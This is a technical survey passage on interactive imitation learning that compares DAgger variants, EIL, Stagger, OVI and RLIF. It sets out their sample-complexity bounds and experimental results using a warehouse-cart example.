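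The example leaves out HG-DAgger's initial demonstrations, which would normally show the worker turning right at the junction. These demonstrations help only in states that the worker visits when driving alone, so when the cart is in other states, the method has only cloning's guarantee.

### Using the quiet steps as well

Spencer and colleagues fill this gap by also using the steps without an intervention. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), first appeared in their 2020 conference paper *Learning from Interventions*. It assumes that the supervisor regards some set G of state-action pairs as good enough. While the learner stays in G, the supervisor does nothing, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as the learner leaves G, the supervisor takes over and brings it back. A step without an intervention therefore shows only that the supervisor found the learner's action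 good enough, not that they would have done the same.

The program sorts the state-action pairs from each run into three sets. The supervisor's actions during a takeover are corrections, the learner's last few steps before the takeover are bad, and its earlier steps are good. If the supervisor takes over after step 60 and the window for bad steps is 15 steps long, steps 1 to 45 are good and steps 46 to 60 are bad. Spencer and colleagues used a 15-step window for their robot car because its planning horizon was also 15 steps.

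The learner has a score Q_θ(s, a), with adjustable weights θ, and always picks the action with the lowest score. Despite the letter, this is not a value function and doesn't predict rewards. With a threshold B, the loss has these terms:

- For a good pair, max(0, Q_θ(s, a) − B), which penalises scores above the threshold.
- For a bad pair, max(0, B − Q_θ(s, a)), which penalises scores below it.
- For a correction, λ times the sum over other actions a′ of max(0, Q_θ(s, a) − Q_θ(s, a′)), which penalises any action that scores lower than the supervisor's.

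The weight λ sets the importance of the corrections, and Spencer and colleagues use λ = 1. Without the first two terms, the method is HG-DAgger.

As written, the loss is zero for a score that equals B for every state and action, even though such a score can't tell a good action from a bad one. An implementation needs a margin, for example max(0, 1 + Q_θ(s, a) − B) in the first term, so that a low loss requires the score to separate the sets.

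The guarantee follows DAgger's proof, with this loss in place of the disagreement rate. At least one of the N rounds produces weights with an expected loss of at most ε_N + g_N over the states that their own policy induces. The proof requires the loss to be convex in θ, which holds when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as it was on the robot car. The same argument works for the first two terms alone, so even a record of emergency stops is enough to bound the regret on those terms.

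The theorem does not bound the return, but if the supervisor follows the value rule of Xue and colleagues, a bound takes two more steps. Suppose that a quiet step loses at most τ = 0.05, as measured by the worker's value function, and that the final policy would cause a takeover in one run out of ten. If the worker took over for the rest of the run in those cases, the combination would return at least 65, as with the shared policy earlier. Without the worker, each of those runs could lose at most 100, or 10 on average across all runs, so the cart alone returns at least 55. An engineer can estimate the takeover frequency by counting, but the value of τ and the claim that the worker never misses a bad step both depend on the supervisor model.

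In tests on a one-tenth-scale car, a person supervised a tight right turn. Cloning had not learned to avoid collisions after 24 demonstrations (1,680 labelled steps). HG-DAgger needed 223 steps of human control and EIL needed 311, so learning from the steps without intervention did not save any human labelling here, but it did improve the driving. The HG-DAgger car ended up weaving because most of its training data consisted of abrupt recoveries. Its jerkiness was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human. In simulation, EIL needed the least human control of all the methods, but it did worse when the supervisor intervened too eagerly or rarely.

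EIL's weak point is its assumption that steps without an intervention are good, since real supervisors are less exact. In the *Q-OIL* study, supervisors took over after progress had stalled for a while, so some of the steps that EIL would label good had contributed to the stall. Labeling a longer window of steps before each intervention as bad helps, but it also mislabels more harmless steps. Spencer and colleagues found in a racing simulation that an inconsistent supervisor limits the learner's performance.

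### A guarantee relative to the supervisor

None of these proofs assumes that the supervisor is good. Foster and colleagues state that their expert is an arbitrary policy and need not be optimal, but the guarantee is always relative to that policy. Even perfect imitation guarantees the cart only the worker's return of 70, and the proof does not use the best possible return of 90.

Luo and colleagues express this as a bound on DAgger's gap to the optimal policy. The first term is the supervisor's own gap, which is 20 for the worker, and the second is the imitation error, the only term that more labels can reduce.

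Their simulations show the effect. They trained supervisors of different quality for three tasks: rotating a pen with a robot hand, making one simulated robot walk, and making another hop. A score of 100 represents the performance of a reference expert.

| Task | Supervisor's score (approx.) | DAgger | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 78 | 73 |
| Pen | 40 | 36 | 60 |
| Pen | 10 | 9 | 29 |
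| Walker | 110 | 58 | 54 |
| Walker | 70 | 20 | 45 |
| Walker | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopper | 110 | 71 | 80 |
| Hopper | 40 | 39 | 41 |
| Hopper | 15 | 20 | 25 |

Both interactive methods got worse as the supervisor did. The learner sometimes beat a weak supervisor, which the theorem allows because it only sets a lower limit. But with the weakest supervisors, both methods did worse on every task than plain cloning without interventions, which scored 54, 44 and 65 on the three tasks. Corrections from a bad enough supervisor can therefore be worse than none. To outperform the supervisor reliably, the learner needs to use values as well as actions.

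### When no policy in the class can match the supervisor

The term ε_N is the lowest error any policy in the class can achieve on the collected states. If the worker brakes for people approaching from the side and the cart has only a front camera, no policy can copy the worker in those states. If this affects 5% of the states the cart visits, ε_N is at least 0.05 however many labels the worker provides. With u = 5, the gap can then be as large as 5 × 100 × 0.05 = 25, so the cart is guaranteed only 45.

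The best front-camera controller achieves a return of 80, which is higher than the worker's. DAgger instead searches for the controller that most resembles the worker, which may be quite different from the best one.

Cloning has a worse theoretical guarantee, because its error is multiplied by T². *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies learning from recordings when the class does not contain the expert. It concludes that, in the worst case, there is little hope of an efficient algorithm that keeps the unavoidable error from being multiplied by a factor that grows with the horizon. It leaves open whether access to a live expert can remove that factor.

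It is also unclear whether the recovery cost u is the right measure of difficulty in this setting. It describes how well the supervisor could recover, and a learner that can't imitate the supervisor may not be able to recover in the same way. For example, the worker might back out of a tight corner by looking over their shoulder, which the cart cannot do. DAgger's bound still holds, but u is small even while the cart is stuck in the corner and ε_N grows. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) lists the choice of measure as an open question.

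*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* makes the clearest progress, by having the learner represent a value function instead of the expert's policy. Suppose the worker passes pillars on the left or the right depending on an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of a box. A policy that copies the worker has to represent this habit, while a value function only has to represent that both sides are equally good. The paper constructs a family of tasks in which any class of policies that includes the expert's must be exponentially large, but a two-dimensional class of value functions is enough.

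The paper's algorithm, OVI, trains the policy one time step at a time. For step h, the learner runs its policy for the earlier steps, and the expert labels each state reached at step h with an action. The algorithm then repeatedly finds the value function, within a given class, that makes the expert's actions look best compared with the learner's, and shifts the learner's probabilities towards actions with a high value under that function. The average of the resulting policies becomes the policy for step h. If the class contains the expert's true value function, the learned policy comes as close to the expert's return as desired with enough labels, even though the learner never sees a reward. The number of labels needed depends on the size of the class of value functions and not on the learner's policy class, but it grows faster with the horizon than DAgger's bound does.

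Interaction is essential here, as the paper also proves that learning from recordings alone can require a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states, even with only two candidate value functions.

In tests on four standard control tasks, the expert was a network with 64 neurons in each of its two hidden layers. DAgger and cloning did well when the learner was the same size, but did worse with smaller learners. OVI did best across learner sizes and still did well with only two neurons per layer. The experiments used a simplified version of OVI with one policy for all time steps, which the theorem does not cover.

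OVI's guarantee is still relative to the expert. Like DAgger, OVI also needs the expert's action in states where nothing has gone wrong. With a human supervisor, this raises the same labelling problem that led Kelly and colleagues to collect labels only during takeovers.

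## How many corrections are needed

DAgger-style labeling takes more of the supervisor's time than recording demonstrations. The extra time is justified only if a label from a state the learner reached is more useful than a recorded one. Of four theoretical papers on this question published between 2020 and 2024, the first and third concluded that it is not, and the second and fourth that it is. All four are correct, because they count different things and make different assumptions about how much is lost in recovering from a mistake.

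### The reset cliff

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, asked how small a gap any algorithm can guarantee from n runs. Their tasks have K states and last T steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and the expert may follow a different rule at every step. One learner receives n recorded runs, while another drives n runs itself and can ask for the expert's action in every state it reaches. The smallest gap either can guarantee is proportional to K·T²/n.

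The proof uses a task that Rajaraman and colleagues later called the reset cliff. A warehouse version has one busy aisle, 50 rarely used bays and a loading dock with a steep edge. In each place, only the worker's action earns a reward of 1, and the cart's next location is then a fresh random draw, which picks each bay with probability 1/(n+1). Any other action sends the cart over the edge, where it earns nothing for the rest of the run.

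With n = 1,000 recorded runs, any given bay has a 37% chance of never appearing at a particular step, such as step 40. Seeing the bay at step 3 doesn't help, because the right action may change from step to step. Across all 50 bays, the cart has about a 1.8% chance at each step of being somewhere it has no label for. If there are many possible actions, it will almost certainly choose the wrong one there. Over 100 steps, the worker collects 100 and the cart about 45.

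Asking the worker doesn't help here. If the cart ignores the advice, it falls and learns nothing more in that run. It learns the most by following the advice at every step, and then its n runs are no different from n recordings.

The frequency of the bays depends on n, the amount of data, so the worst-case warehouse is different for each n. The theorem limits the guarantee an algorithm can achieve across all tasks, but any particular warehouse still gets easier with more data. Plain cloning reaches this limit when the expert is deterministic and is within a logarithmic factor of it when the expert randomises.

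A simulator can reduce the gap even though a live expert can't. If the learner knows exactly how actions lead to new states, the 2020 paper's algorithm MIMIC-MD brings the gap down to about K·T^1.5/n, a tenfold reduction when T = 100. It copies the expert wherever a recording shows what to do. Elsewhere, it chooses actions to match how often the expert visits each state in a held-out half of the recordings.

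### When mistakes are recoverable

In the reset cliff, even the expert cannot recover from a fall. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues called this example pathological in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (2021), since a driver who makes a mistake can usually correct it. They therefore assumed that the recovery cost is at most u, which reduces the interactive learner's gap to about u·K·T/n.

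They obtain this rate by completing the regret argument behind DAgger, which doesn't by itself bound the disagreement rate. In their setting the expert's policy is one of the candidates, so the best policy in hindsight never disagrees with the expert, and the learner's disagreement rate is just its regret. They construct a learner whose regret is about K/n, and multiplying by u·T gives the bound. The bound is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, once n is at least K·T. They show this by multiplying all the rewards in the reset cliff by u/T, so that even a fall loses at most u in reward.

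Being able to recover from mistakes doesn't help a learner that has only recordings. The 2021 paper proves this by adding an action at the bottom of the cliff that takes the cart back up. The expert would now lose about one step by making a mistake, but it never falls, so the recordings never show the recovery action. With at least T actions to choose from, a learner without access to the expert has a fixed chance of not finding that action before the run ends, and its worst-case gap is still K·T²/n. An interactive learner that falls can ask the expert which action to take. For runs of 100 steps and u = 5, the interactive bound is 20 times smaller.

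### One rule for all steps

Much of the T² in these results comes from allowing the expert a separate rule at every step, so a run of 100 steps gives only one example of each rule. A robot's controller usually applies a single network at every step, so the same run gives 100 examples of one rule. For experts whose policy is a linear classifier with k features, Rajaraman and colleagues found that cloning's gap is about k·T²/n if the weights change from step to step and k·T/n if they don't.

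Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning with the logarithmic loss, R·ln N_c/n, covers both cases. If the expert can choose any of A actions in each of K states at each of T steps, there are A^(K·T) candidate policies, so ln N_c = K·T·ln A. Since the largest total reward R is T, the bound is K·T²·ln A/n, which matches the reset-cliff rate apart from the factor ln A. If the expert uses the same rule at every step, there are only A^K candidates and the bound is K·T·ln A/n. Task length therefore matters mainly because it can increase the number of choices the learner has to learn.

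Foster and colleagues concluded that interaction cannot improve on this rate in general, but they measured data in whole runs. A run in which the expert labels all 100 states therefore counts the same as one in which the expert drives.

### Counting single labels

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. Their algorithm, Stagger, is DAgger with one label per round. In each round, the learner runs its current policy, the expert gives the right action for one randomly chosen state from that run, and the learner updates its policy before the next run. After training, each run follows a single policy chosen at random from those produced during training.

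They assume that the expert is deterministic, that the class contains the expert's policy and that mistakes cost at most u. After m labels, with probability 1 − p, the gap is at most

u·T·(ln N_c + 2 ln(1/p))/m

Each label gives an unbiased estimate of how often the current policy disagrees with the expert in the states that policy visits. Because some candidate agrees with the expert everywhere, the learner's total disagreement stays below roughly ln N_c regardless of the number of rounds. The average over m rounds is therefore at most about ln N_c/m, and by the performance-difference lemma, the performance gap to the expert is at most about u·T times that average.

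The earlier bound for DAgger had the same form, u·T·ln N_c/n, but n was the number of fully labelled runs. One label in Stagger improves the bound as much as a hundred did in that analysis. When the expert labels a whole run, all the labels concern the same policy, and the learner can't use the first label to decide where to collect the next.

The table compares the bounds, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors. The number of runs is n, and the number of labelled states is m.

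| What the bound counts | Expert's policy | Cost of one mistake | Recordings only | Expert labels the learner's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | separate rule for each step, K states | unlimited | K·T²/n | K·T²/n |
| Runs | separate rule for each step, K states | at most u | K·T²/n | u·K·T/n |
| Runs | one of N_c candidates | unlimited | R·ln N_c/n | no better in general |
| Labelled states | one of N_c candidates | at most u | R·T·ln N_c/m | u·T·ln N_c/m |

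For the cart with a million candidate policies, R = 100, u = 5 and a target gap of 5, Stagger needs about 1,400 labels, ignoring constants and the failure probability. Cloning needs about 280 recorded runs, which contain 28,000 labelled states. If a live label costs C times as much as a recorded one, Stagger is cheaper when C is below R/u, here 20. If u, the most a mistake can lose, were 50, the limit would fall to 2, and recording the worker's driving may be just as good.

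This count leaves out the learner's driving time, as does Li and Zhang's analysis. Stagger uses a full run for each label, so the cart would drive for nearly four hours to collect 1,400 of them. Li and Zhang also leave open how to count a takeover, in which the supervisor gives a series of corrections in a row, which may take less effort than answering the same number of separate questions. Their bound wouldn't cover takeovers anyway, because Stagger collects labels at random moments, when usually nothing has gone wrong, while a method like HG-DAgger gets labels only after something has.

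Li and Zhang tested Stagger on four simulated robot-control tasks with runs of 1,000 steps. On several tasks, Stagger matched or beat cloning while using half as many labels, though its advantage was smaller on the easier tasks. The theorem assumes a finite set of actions, but the robots' actions were continuous, so the experiments support the general idea more than the formula.

### Recordings first, then questions

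Most projects have some recordings before supervision starts. Li and Zhang's second algorithm, Warm-Stagger, discards every candidate policy that contradicts a recording and runs Stagger on the rest. Its guarantee is about as good as the better of learning from the recordings alone and running Stagger alone, although the part for the recordings may contain a logarithm up to T times larger.

On some tasks, Warm-Stagger, which combines the two methods, does far better than either alone. Li and Zhang construct a task in which the expert drives along the edge of a cliff and occasionally drifts onto a safe slope. A wrong action is fatal at the edge, but on the slope it leads to a rest area, which the expert knows how to leave but never visits. Recordings cover the edge well but never include the rest area, so a cloned policy gets stuck there unless it has seen nearly the whole slope. Stagger's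 early policies keep falling off the edge before they have learned much about it. With K states, both methods can still lose a large share of the reward after about K·T labels. Warm-Stagger learns the edge from about K recorded states and then needs only a few questions, mainly about the rest area.

In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, cloning still did badly after it had seen 80% of the slope. Warm-Stagger did much better than either method when it started with 800 recorded state-action pairs. With only 200 pairs, it had to explore the edge first.

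On the four robot tasks, Li and Zhang also tried counting each live label as two recorded ones. With the same total budget, a suitable mix of the two did better overall than either kind alone.

### Paying for a learner that cannot copy the expert

The bounds above assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy. OVI, the algorithm from *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, does without this assumption, but its guarantee requires far more labels, on the order of

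T⁵·V⁴·ln A·ln N_Q/ε⁴

where V is the largest possible total reward, N_Q is the number of candidate value functions and ε is the allowed gap. For the cart, with T and V both 100 and ε = 5, the factor in front of the logarithms is already more than 10¹⁵. The bound is therefore no use for planning a training budget, although OVI's good results in small experiments suggest that the true requirement is much lower.

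A learner of this kind also needs a lot of practice. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* describes how to reduce this by starting practice runs from states in the expert's recordings instead of the usual starting point. The reduction can be exponential, because the learner no longer has to find the useful states by itself. Someone has to put the robot into those states, which is easy in a simulator and possible for a cart that a worker can push into an aisle.

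### Runs that end at the first mistake

DAgger and Stagger let the learner carry on after a mistake, but many supervisors don't. They may stop it, show it the right action and send it back to the start, so nobody finds out what it would have done next. In *Learning from First Discrepancies with Joint Reset and Pilot Guarantees*, Certik (2026) works out how many such runs are enough. The learner sees the right action at each stop, which gives it more information than the timing of the intervention, the only signal in Luo and colleagues' sample-complexity result.

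Suppose the cart works through a list of up to D = 50 boxes and decides whether to load each one. Before each run, the learner picks one rule, which Certik calls the pilot, from a fixed class and cannot change it during the run. The worker stops the run at the first wrong decision, and the learner sees the boxes and right answers only up to and including that decision. If the cart gets through the list, the learner also sees the outcome of the whole job. The lists come from one unknown distribution, and the cart's decisions do not affect what is on them.

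The bound on the number of runs depends on how rich the class of rules is. The usual measure is its VC dimension d, the largest number of boxes on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of "load" and "leave". Let f be an upper limit on how often the best rule in the class makes a mistake somewhere in a run, L an upper limit on the lowest expected loss, and ε the allowed excess over that loss. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of runs is

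(d + 1)·(D·(f + ε) + L)/ε²

If the loss is 1 for a run with a mistake and 0 otherwise, f and L are equal and the formula reduces to (d + 1)·D·(f + ε)/ε². With d = 10, D = 50, ε = 0.1 and a perfect rule in the class, the formula gives 11 × 50/0.1 = 5,500 runs. If the best rule fails in one run out of ten, it gives about 11,000.

The learner also returns an interval no wider than ε that, with the chosen probability, contains both the loss of the rule it picked and the lowest loss in the class. An engineer therefore learns which rule to use and how good it is.

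Certik also bounds the number of different rules the learner tries, at about D·(1 + f/ε). In the example, this bound is 50 if the best rule is perfect and 100 if it fails one time in ten. The bound matters when each new controller needs a safety check before it may drive.

#### Why the visible decisions mislead

Choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the decisions seen so far can fail even when every answer is correct, because the rule in control determined which decisions were seen.

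Suppose rule X gets the first box wrong in 10% of runs and makes no other mistakes. In those runs, rule Y gets the first box right but the second wrong, and it makes a mistake in another 5% of runs. When X is used, the worker stops the bad runs at the first box, where Y's answer is correct. On the visible decisions, X fails in 10% of runs and Y in only 5%, so the learner picks Y, even though Y actually fails in 15% of runs.

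Certik's learner corrects for this by exploring deliberately. It first finds a rule that rarely makes mistakes, so that most runs go a long way. It then draws its pilots from a mixture that picks this rule with probability at least one half, and weights each observation by the inverse of its chance of being seen. If only one run in four reaches the second box, each observation there counts four times. The learner repeats this in stages, and each mixture includes rules from earlier stages that got further down the list.

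#### Why fewer runs are not enough

Certik proves that the dependence on each quantity is necessary in the worst case. In an example for the number of runs, a small share of the lists are hard, and each hard list is a binary search for one of d hidden thresholds, so every right answer is an unpredictable yes or no. A rule learned without seeing the answers does no better than guessing, so on average it reveals at most two new ones before its first mistake. For d = 10 and D = 50 there are 500 answers to find, which takes about 250 hard runs, or 2,500 runs in total if one in ten is hard. A worker who let the cart finish and marked every decision would reveal all 50 answers in a single hard run.

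The learner also needs a minimum number of different rules, for a similar reason. A pilot that meets the same hard list again stops at the same place, so the learner has to change rules to see past that point. The exception is a list with a single decision, where the learner always sees the answer. One pilot is then enough if the only goal is to avoid mistakes.

These lower bounds apply for ε up to 1/16, or up to 1/128 when the loss counts only whether a mistake occurred, so they do not cover the example's ε = 0.1.

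The figure of 5,500 is not a reliable guide to the number of runs needed either, because Certik's procedure reaches linear growth in D only for lists of several thousand decisions. For shorter lists, the number of runs grows like D², or 11 × 50²/0.1 = 275,000 in the example, before constants and logarithms. The procedure may also need exponential computing time, because it lists every pattern of answers that the class can produce on the boxes seen so far.

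The assumption about the lists also restricts the result. A cart's steering affects the situations it meets next, so the theorem suits separate decisions, such as which boxes to load, better than it suits driving.

### If the labels are not exact

All of these bounds assume that the labels are exact or come from one fixed policy. Certik's result requires exact labels, so it doesn't hold if the supervisor sometimes stops a correct run. Suppose the worker interrupts one good decision in twenty, as in the model of Luo and colleagues with q = 0.95. A perfect rule would then finish a list of 50 boxes without interruption only 8% of the time, and the learner would treat the other 92% of runs as failures.

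The 2020 bound of Rajaraman and colleagues for behavior cloning allows a stochastic expert, so it covers a worker who occasionally steers wrongly, provided the chance of each mistake depends only on the state and the step. The learner then copies the mistakes as part of the worker's policy, and the guarantee is relative to the worker's performance with those mistakes included.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies experts whose feedback is noisy. It compares learning from recordings with on-policy distillation, in which the learner produces the sequences and the expert gives feedback on them, and proves better guarantees for distillation. Noise is therefore a reason to collect feedback on the learner's own behaviour, as is easy recovery from mistakes. The paper also covers a deterministic expert whose answers have been corrupted in a way the learner doesn't know. In its experiments,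 one model learns from another on modular addition and school mathematics problems, so they don't test a human supervisor.

Human corrections don't seem to come from one fixed policy. *Q-OIL* scored about 40,000 steps of human takeover with a near-optimal value function. The corrections were worse than both the optimal policy's actions and ordinary human demonstrations, and they did not reliably improve the robot's situation. In the same states, the fully trained robot preferred different actions with values at least as high. One explanation in the paper is that supervisors cannot see the robot's whole plan, so they may correct it towards a different strategy, such as grasping an object from the other side.

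Warm-Stagger has a particular problem if the worker drives one way when recording and another way when rescuing the cart. It keeps only the policies that match the recordings exactly, and its proof requires one of them to match every later correction too, but in this case there may be no such policy.

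## Learning from the timing of interventions alone

When a supervisor's corrections are poor, the learner can ignore them and learn only from when the supervisor steps in. For example, a worker who steers a cart badly around a pallet may still have been right that the cart was about to hit it. Spencer and colleagues had already treated both takeovers and their absence as judgements on the learner, but their method also copies the corrections. RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback), by Luo and colleagues, does not copy them. It turns the timing of interventions into a reward and uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to search for the policy with the highest return.

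### A penalty for causing a takeover

The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The learner never sees the real task reward. After each round, it adds all the steps to its data, including those the supervisor drove, and trains the policy again. The learner has to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from steps that a different policy chose. It uses the supervisor's driving as evidence of what happens after each action, and doesn't try to imitate it.

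The penalty applies to only one step, but it also lowers the value of the earlier actions that led there. With a discount factor of 0.99, if the cart turns into an aisle where the worker always takes over 20 steps later, the turn has a value of about −0.99²⁰, or −0.82. The cart therefore learns not to enter the aisle, whereas training on corrections would teach it how to get out.

Luo and colleagues first tested the idea on a 6-by-6 grid, small enough to solve exactly. The learner had to follow a particular route between two corners, with interventions as its only feedback. After 20 rounds of five attempts each, its policy matched the optimal policy along the route, although its value function differed from the true one.

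### The guarantee and its proof

The analysis uses a reward of 1 for a step without an intervention and 0 for a step with one, which ranks policies in the same order. Luo and colleagues assume that the reliability q is above one half, and that π_S and π_J, the policy behind the judging function Q_J, both have the highest possible return under the intervention reward. This means the supervisor would never correct either policy, apart from false alarms.

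Their theorem then covers any learner that maximizes the intervention reward:

J(π_L) ≥ max( J(π_S), J(π_J) ) − τρ/(1−γ)

Here ρ is the larger of the learner's two disagreement rates, with π_S and with π_J, over the learner's own states.

The proof uses the performance-difference lemma. With q = 0.95, an acceptable action earns an average intervention reward of 0.95 and a bad one earns 0.05. By assumption, some policy takes an acceptable action at every step, so a learner that maximizes the return from this reward must do the same in every state it reaches. By the lemma, J(π_L) − J(π_J) is 1/(1−γ) times the average advantage of the learner's actions, measured by π_J's value function over the learner's states. The advantage is zero where the two policies agree. Where they disagree, it is at least −τ, because a larger loss would make the action a bad one. The average is therefore at least −τρ.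 The same steps work for π_S, so the learner's return is at least the larger of the two lower bounds.

For the cart, τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1 give a loss of at most 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. But RLIF doesn't train the cart to copy anyone, so ρ may be close to 1, in which case the loss can reach 5.

Luo and colleagues' proof bounds the absolute difference between the two returns. That would also mean the learner can't beat the supervisor by more than 0.5, even though the method is meant to let it do better. Only the one-sided bound holds, because the rule limits how much worse the learner's action can be but not how much better.

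A task with one state and two actions, worth 1 and 0, shows that the bound can't be improved in general. Suppose π_J picks the good action 90% of the time and τ = 0.05. A learner that picks it 85% of the time is still acceptable and loses 0.05 at every step, or 5 in total, which is exactly what the bound allows when ρ = 1. Luo and colleagues give the same example with the sign reversed, so their learner picks the good action more often than π_J does, and the example doesn't show that the bound can't be improved.

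### What the assumption already grants

The theorem assumes that π_S never triggers a justified intervention, so the proof applies to π_S as well as to the learner, and π_S can be worse than π_J by at most τ/(1−γ). The theorem therefore doesn't show that a learner can become as good as the supervisor's judgement however badly the supervisor acts. If the worker's driving has a return of 70 and τ = 0.05, the judging policy returns at most 75, so the theorem can't guarantee the cart a return of more than 75.

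A larger tolerance τ doesn't improve the guarantee. The assumption lets the worker judge like the optimal policy, whose return is 90, only if τ is at least 0.2. The bound then allows a loss of up to 20, which brings the guarantee back to 70. The worker's own policy also maximizes the intervention reward, so training could end with a copy of the worker, and no guarantee that covers every policy maximizing this reward can exceed 70. If RLIF does turn a weak supervisor into a strong learner, this kind of guarantee can't explain why.

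The proof also uses a different intervention rule from the one Luo and colleagues state. The stated rule compares the learner's action with the supervisor's own action, using Q_J. In the proof, the supervisor intervenes if the learner's action is more than τ worse than π_J's action according to Q_J, or more than τ worse than π_S's action according to π_S's value function.

Under the stated rule, the theorem is false. Let π_J be the optimal policy, with return 90. A cart that copies the worker exactly never chooses an action worse than the worker's, so it earns the highest possible intervention reward. Its return is 70, but the theorem guarantees at least 85. Under the stated rule, the lemma guarantees only 90 − 100 × (g + τ), where g is the average amount by which the worker's actions fall short of optimal in the states the cart visits. With g = 0.2, the guarantee is 65.

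### Data for which goal?

Luo and colleagues also bound the amount of data. For a task with K states, the number of steps is about

K·C/((1−γ)³·ε²)

up to constants and logarithms. The coefficient C measures how well the supervisor covers the task. It is the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy uses a state and action and how often the supervisor does. With 1,000 states, C = 10 and ε = 1, the cart needs about 10 billion steps, or some 30 years of driving.

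The accuracy ε refers to the return under the intervention reward, so the result covers how soon the cart almost stops causing interventions, but not how well it then carries boxes. The lemma can connect the two. At q = 0.95, each bad step lowers the intervention reward by 0.9, so a shortfall of 1 allows about 1.1 bad steps within the effective horizon. If the recovery cost, defined here with the judging policy driving afterwards, is 5, the cart loses up to about 5.6 on top of the τρ/(1−γ) in the theorem. If it is 70, the bound is vacuous.

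The proof also overestimates coverage. It assumes that a share q of the data comes from the supervisor, but q is the probability that the supervisor intervenes on a bad action. Once the cart drives well, the supervisor intervenes only in false alarms, on about 5% of steps at q = 0.95.

### What the experiments show

The practical results are much stronger than the theorem. Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with the same simulated tasks and supervisors as DAgger and HG-DAgger. The supervisors intervened either according to the value rule or at random moments, regardless of the learner's behaviour. A score of 100 again represents the reference expert.

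| Task | Supervisor's score (approx.) | RLIF, value rule | RLIF, random timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 |
| Pen | 40 | 81 | 34 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 |
| Walker | 70 | 100 | 76 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 |
| Hopper | 40 | 108 | 104 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 |

With the value rule, and unlike with DAgger and HG-DAgger, the supervisor's acting skill made almost no difference on the walker and the hopper.

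The supervisor's judgement made a large difference to the learner's score. For the walker, Luo and colleagues kept the same weak supervisor, which scores about 20, and replaced only the function it judges by. The learner scored 103 with a judging function from a policy scoring 110, 67 with one from a policy scoring 60, and 34 with one from a policy scoring 10. A strong supervisor didn't make up for poor judgement. With a supervisor scoring 110 and the worst judging function, the learner averaged 79, with a standard deviation of 50 between runs.

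These supervisors are far outside the theorem's assumption. A policy scoring 20 and a judging policy scoring 110 can both avoid correction only if the tolerance is so large that the theorem guarantees no more than the weak supervisor's performance. The tolerance was large in the experiments, where the supervisor intervened when the learner's action had less than about 97% of the value of the supervisor's action.

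That threshold is loose for a robot that acts many times a second. Suppose the cart is in a state worth 60 and stands still for one step. If the judging policy drives from then on, the cart has lost one step, and the value is 0.99 × 60 = 59.4. This 1% loss is too small for the worker to intervene. The same holds at every later step, so a cart that never moves never triggers the rule. The theorem's bound is also vacuous here, because 3% of the value, multiplied by the effective horizon of 100, is three times the value.

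The experiments also used a discount of 0.99. If the same arithmetic holds for the walker, the interventions can't be the only reason it learned to walk quickly. The starting data also helped. It contained 10 recorded runs for the walker and 50 for the hopper, taken from public datasets of expert behaviour. Luo and colleagues gave every recorded step a reward of 0, the best available, which encouraged the algorithm to stay near what the expert did.

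The results with random timing support this reading. Random timing carries no information about the task, yet the hopper scored between 75 and 104 with it, compared with 65 for plain cloning, so the recordings and the supervisor's driving must account for the gain. On the walker, which had fewer recordings, the score under random timing fell with the supervisor's own, from 107 to 19. The choice of algorithm mattered too. Luo and colleagues used RLPD, which is designed to combine recorded and new data. A baseline with IQL, another reinforcement learning method, averaged 38 on the walker under the same value rule, while RLIF averaged 104.

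In experiments on a real robot arm, the timing of a human operator's interventions was enough for the arm to learn to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm and to unfold a cloth by hooking it. The operator took over with a 3D mouse whenever the robot seemed to be doing badly. Starting from five poor demonstrations, the arm succeeded in all 20 test trials of the peg task after six rounds, which took about 20 minutes, and in 95% of the cloth trials after seven. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds, and the operator stepped in whenever progress looked poor, so the robot had few ways to avoid takeovers other than doing the task.

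RLIF did less well in a longer test by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*. A simulated arm had to open a cabinet, with a human operator deciding when to intervene and a trained program supplying the corrective moves. For the first 3,000 training steps, the original RLIF performed about as well as a version that also received a reward for success and a penalty for safety violations, but then its performance fell rapidly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the learner avoiding interventions without any signal to guide it towards the goal.

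Zhang and colleagues' own method, GAINS, adds a reward of 10 for success to the penalty of 1 for causing an intervention. Because human timing is inconsistent, it learns the whole distribution of returns instead of the average, and it favors actions whose bad outcomes are least bad. Its success rate was 22% higher than that of RLIF with the added rewards. GAINS was sensitive to the balance between the reward and the penalty. A change to the training loss that weakened the effect of the success reward lowered the success rate by 30.7% on a box-arranging task. It also reduced safety violations, because the arm became too cautious to make enough progress.

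### The policies that never cause an intervention

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* represents each policy by its visit distribution, a list of numbers giving the discounted share of time the policy spends taking each action in each state. If the learner may choose any policy, including random ones, these lists form a polytope, a solid with flat sides and corners. The average rate of interventions is a weighted sum of the numbers in a list, with the intervention probabilities φ(s, a) as weights. This rate is lowest on a face of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge or a whole side.

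Suppose the cart had only three basic behaviours: staying parked (return 0), driving carefully (return 85) and racing past people (return 88). The worker presses stop only when the cart races past people. Mixtures of the three behaviours form a triangle, and the edge between "parked" and "careful" contains every policy with no interventions. RLIF moves the cart to this edge, but the intervention reward is the same everywhere on it.

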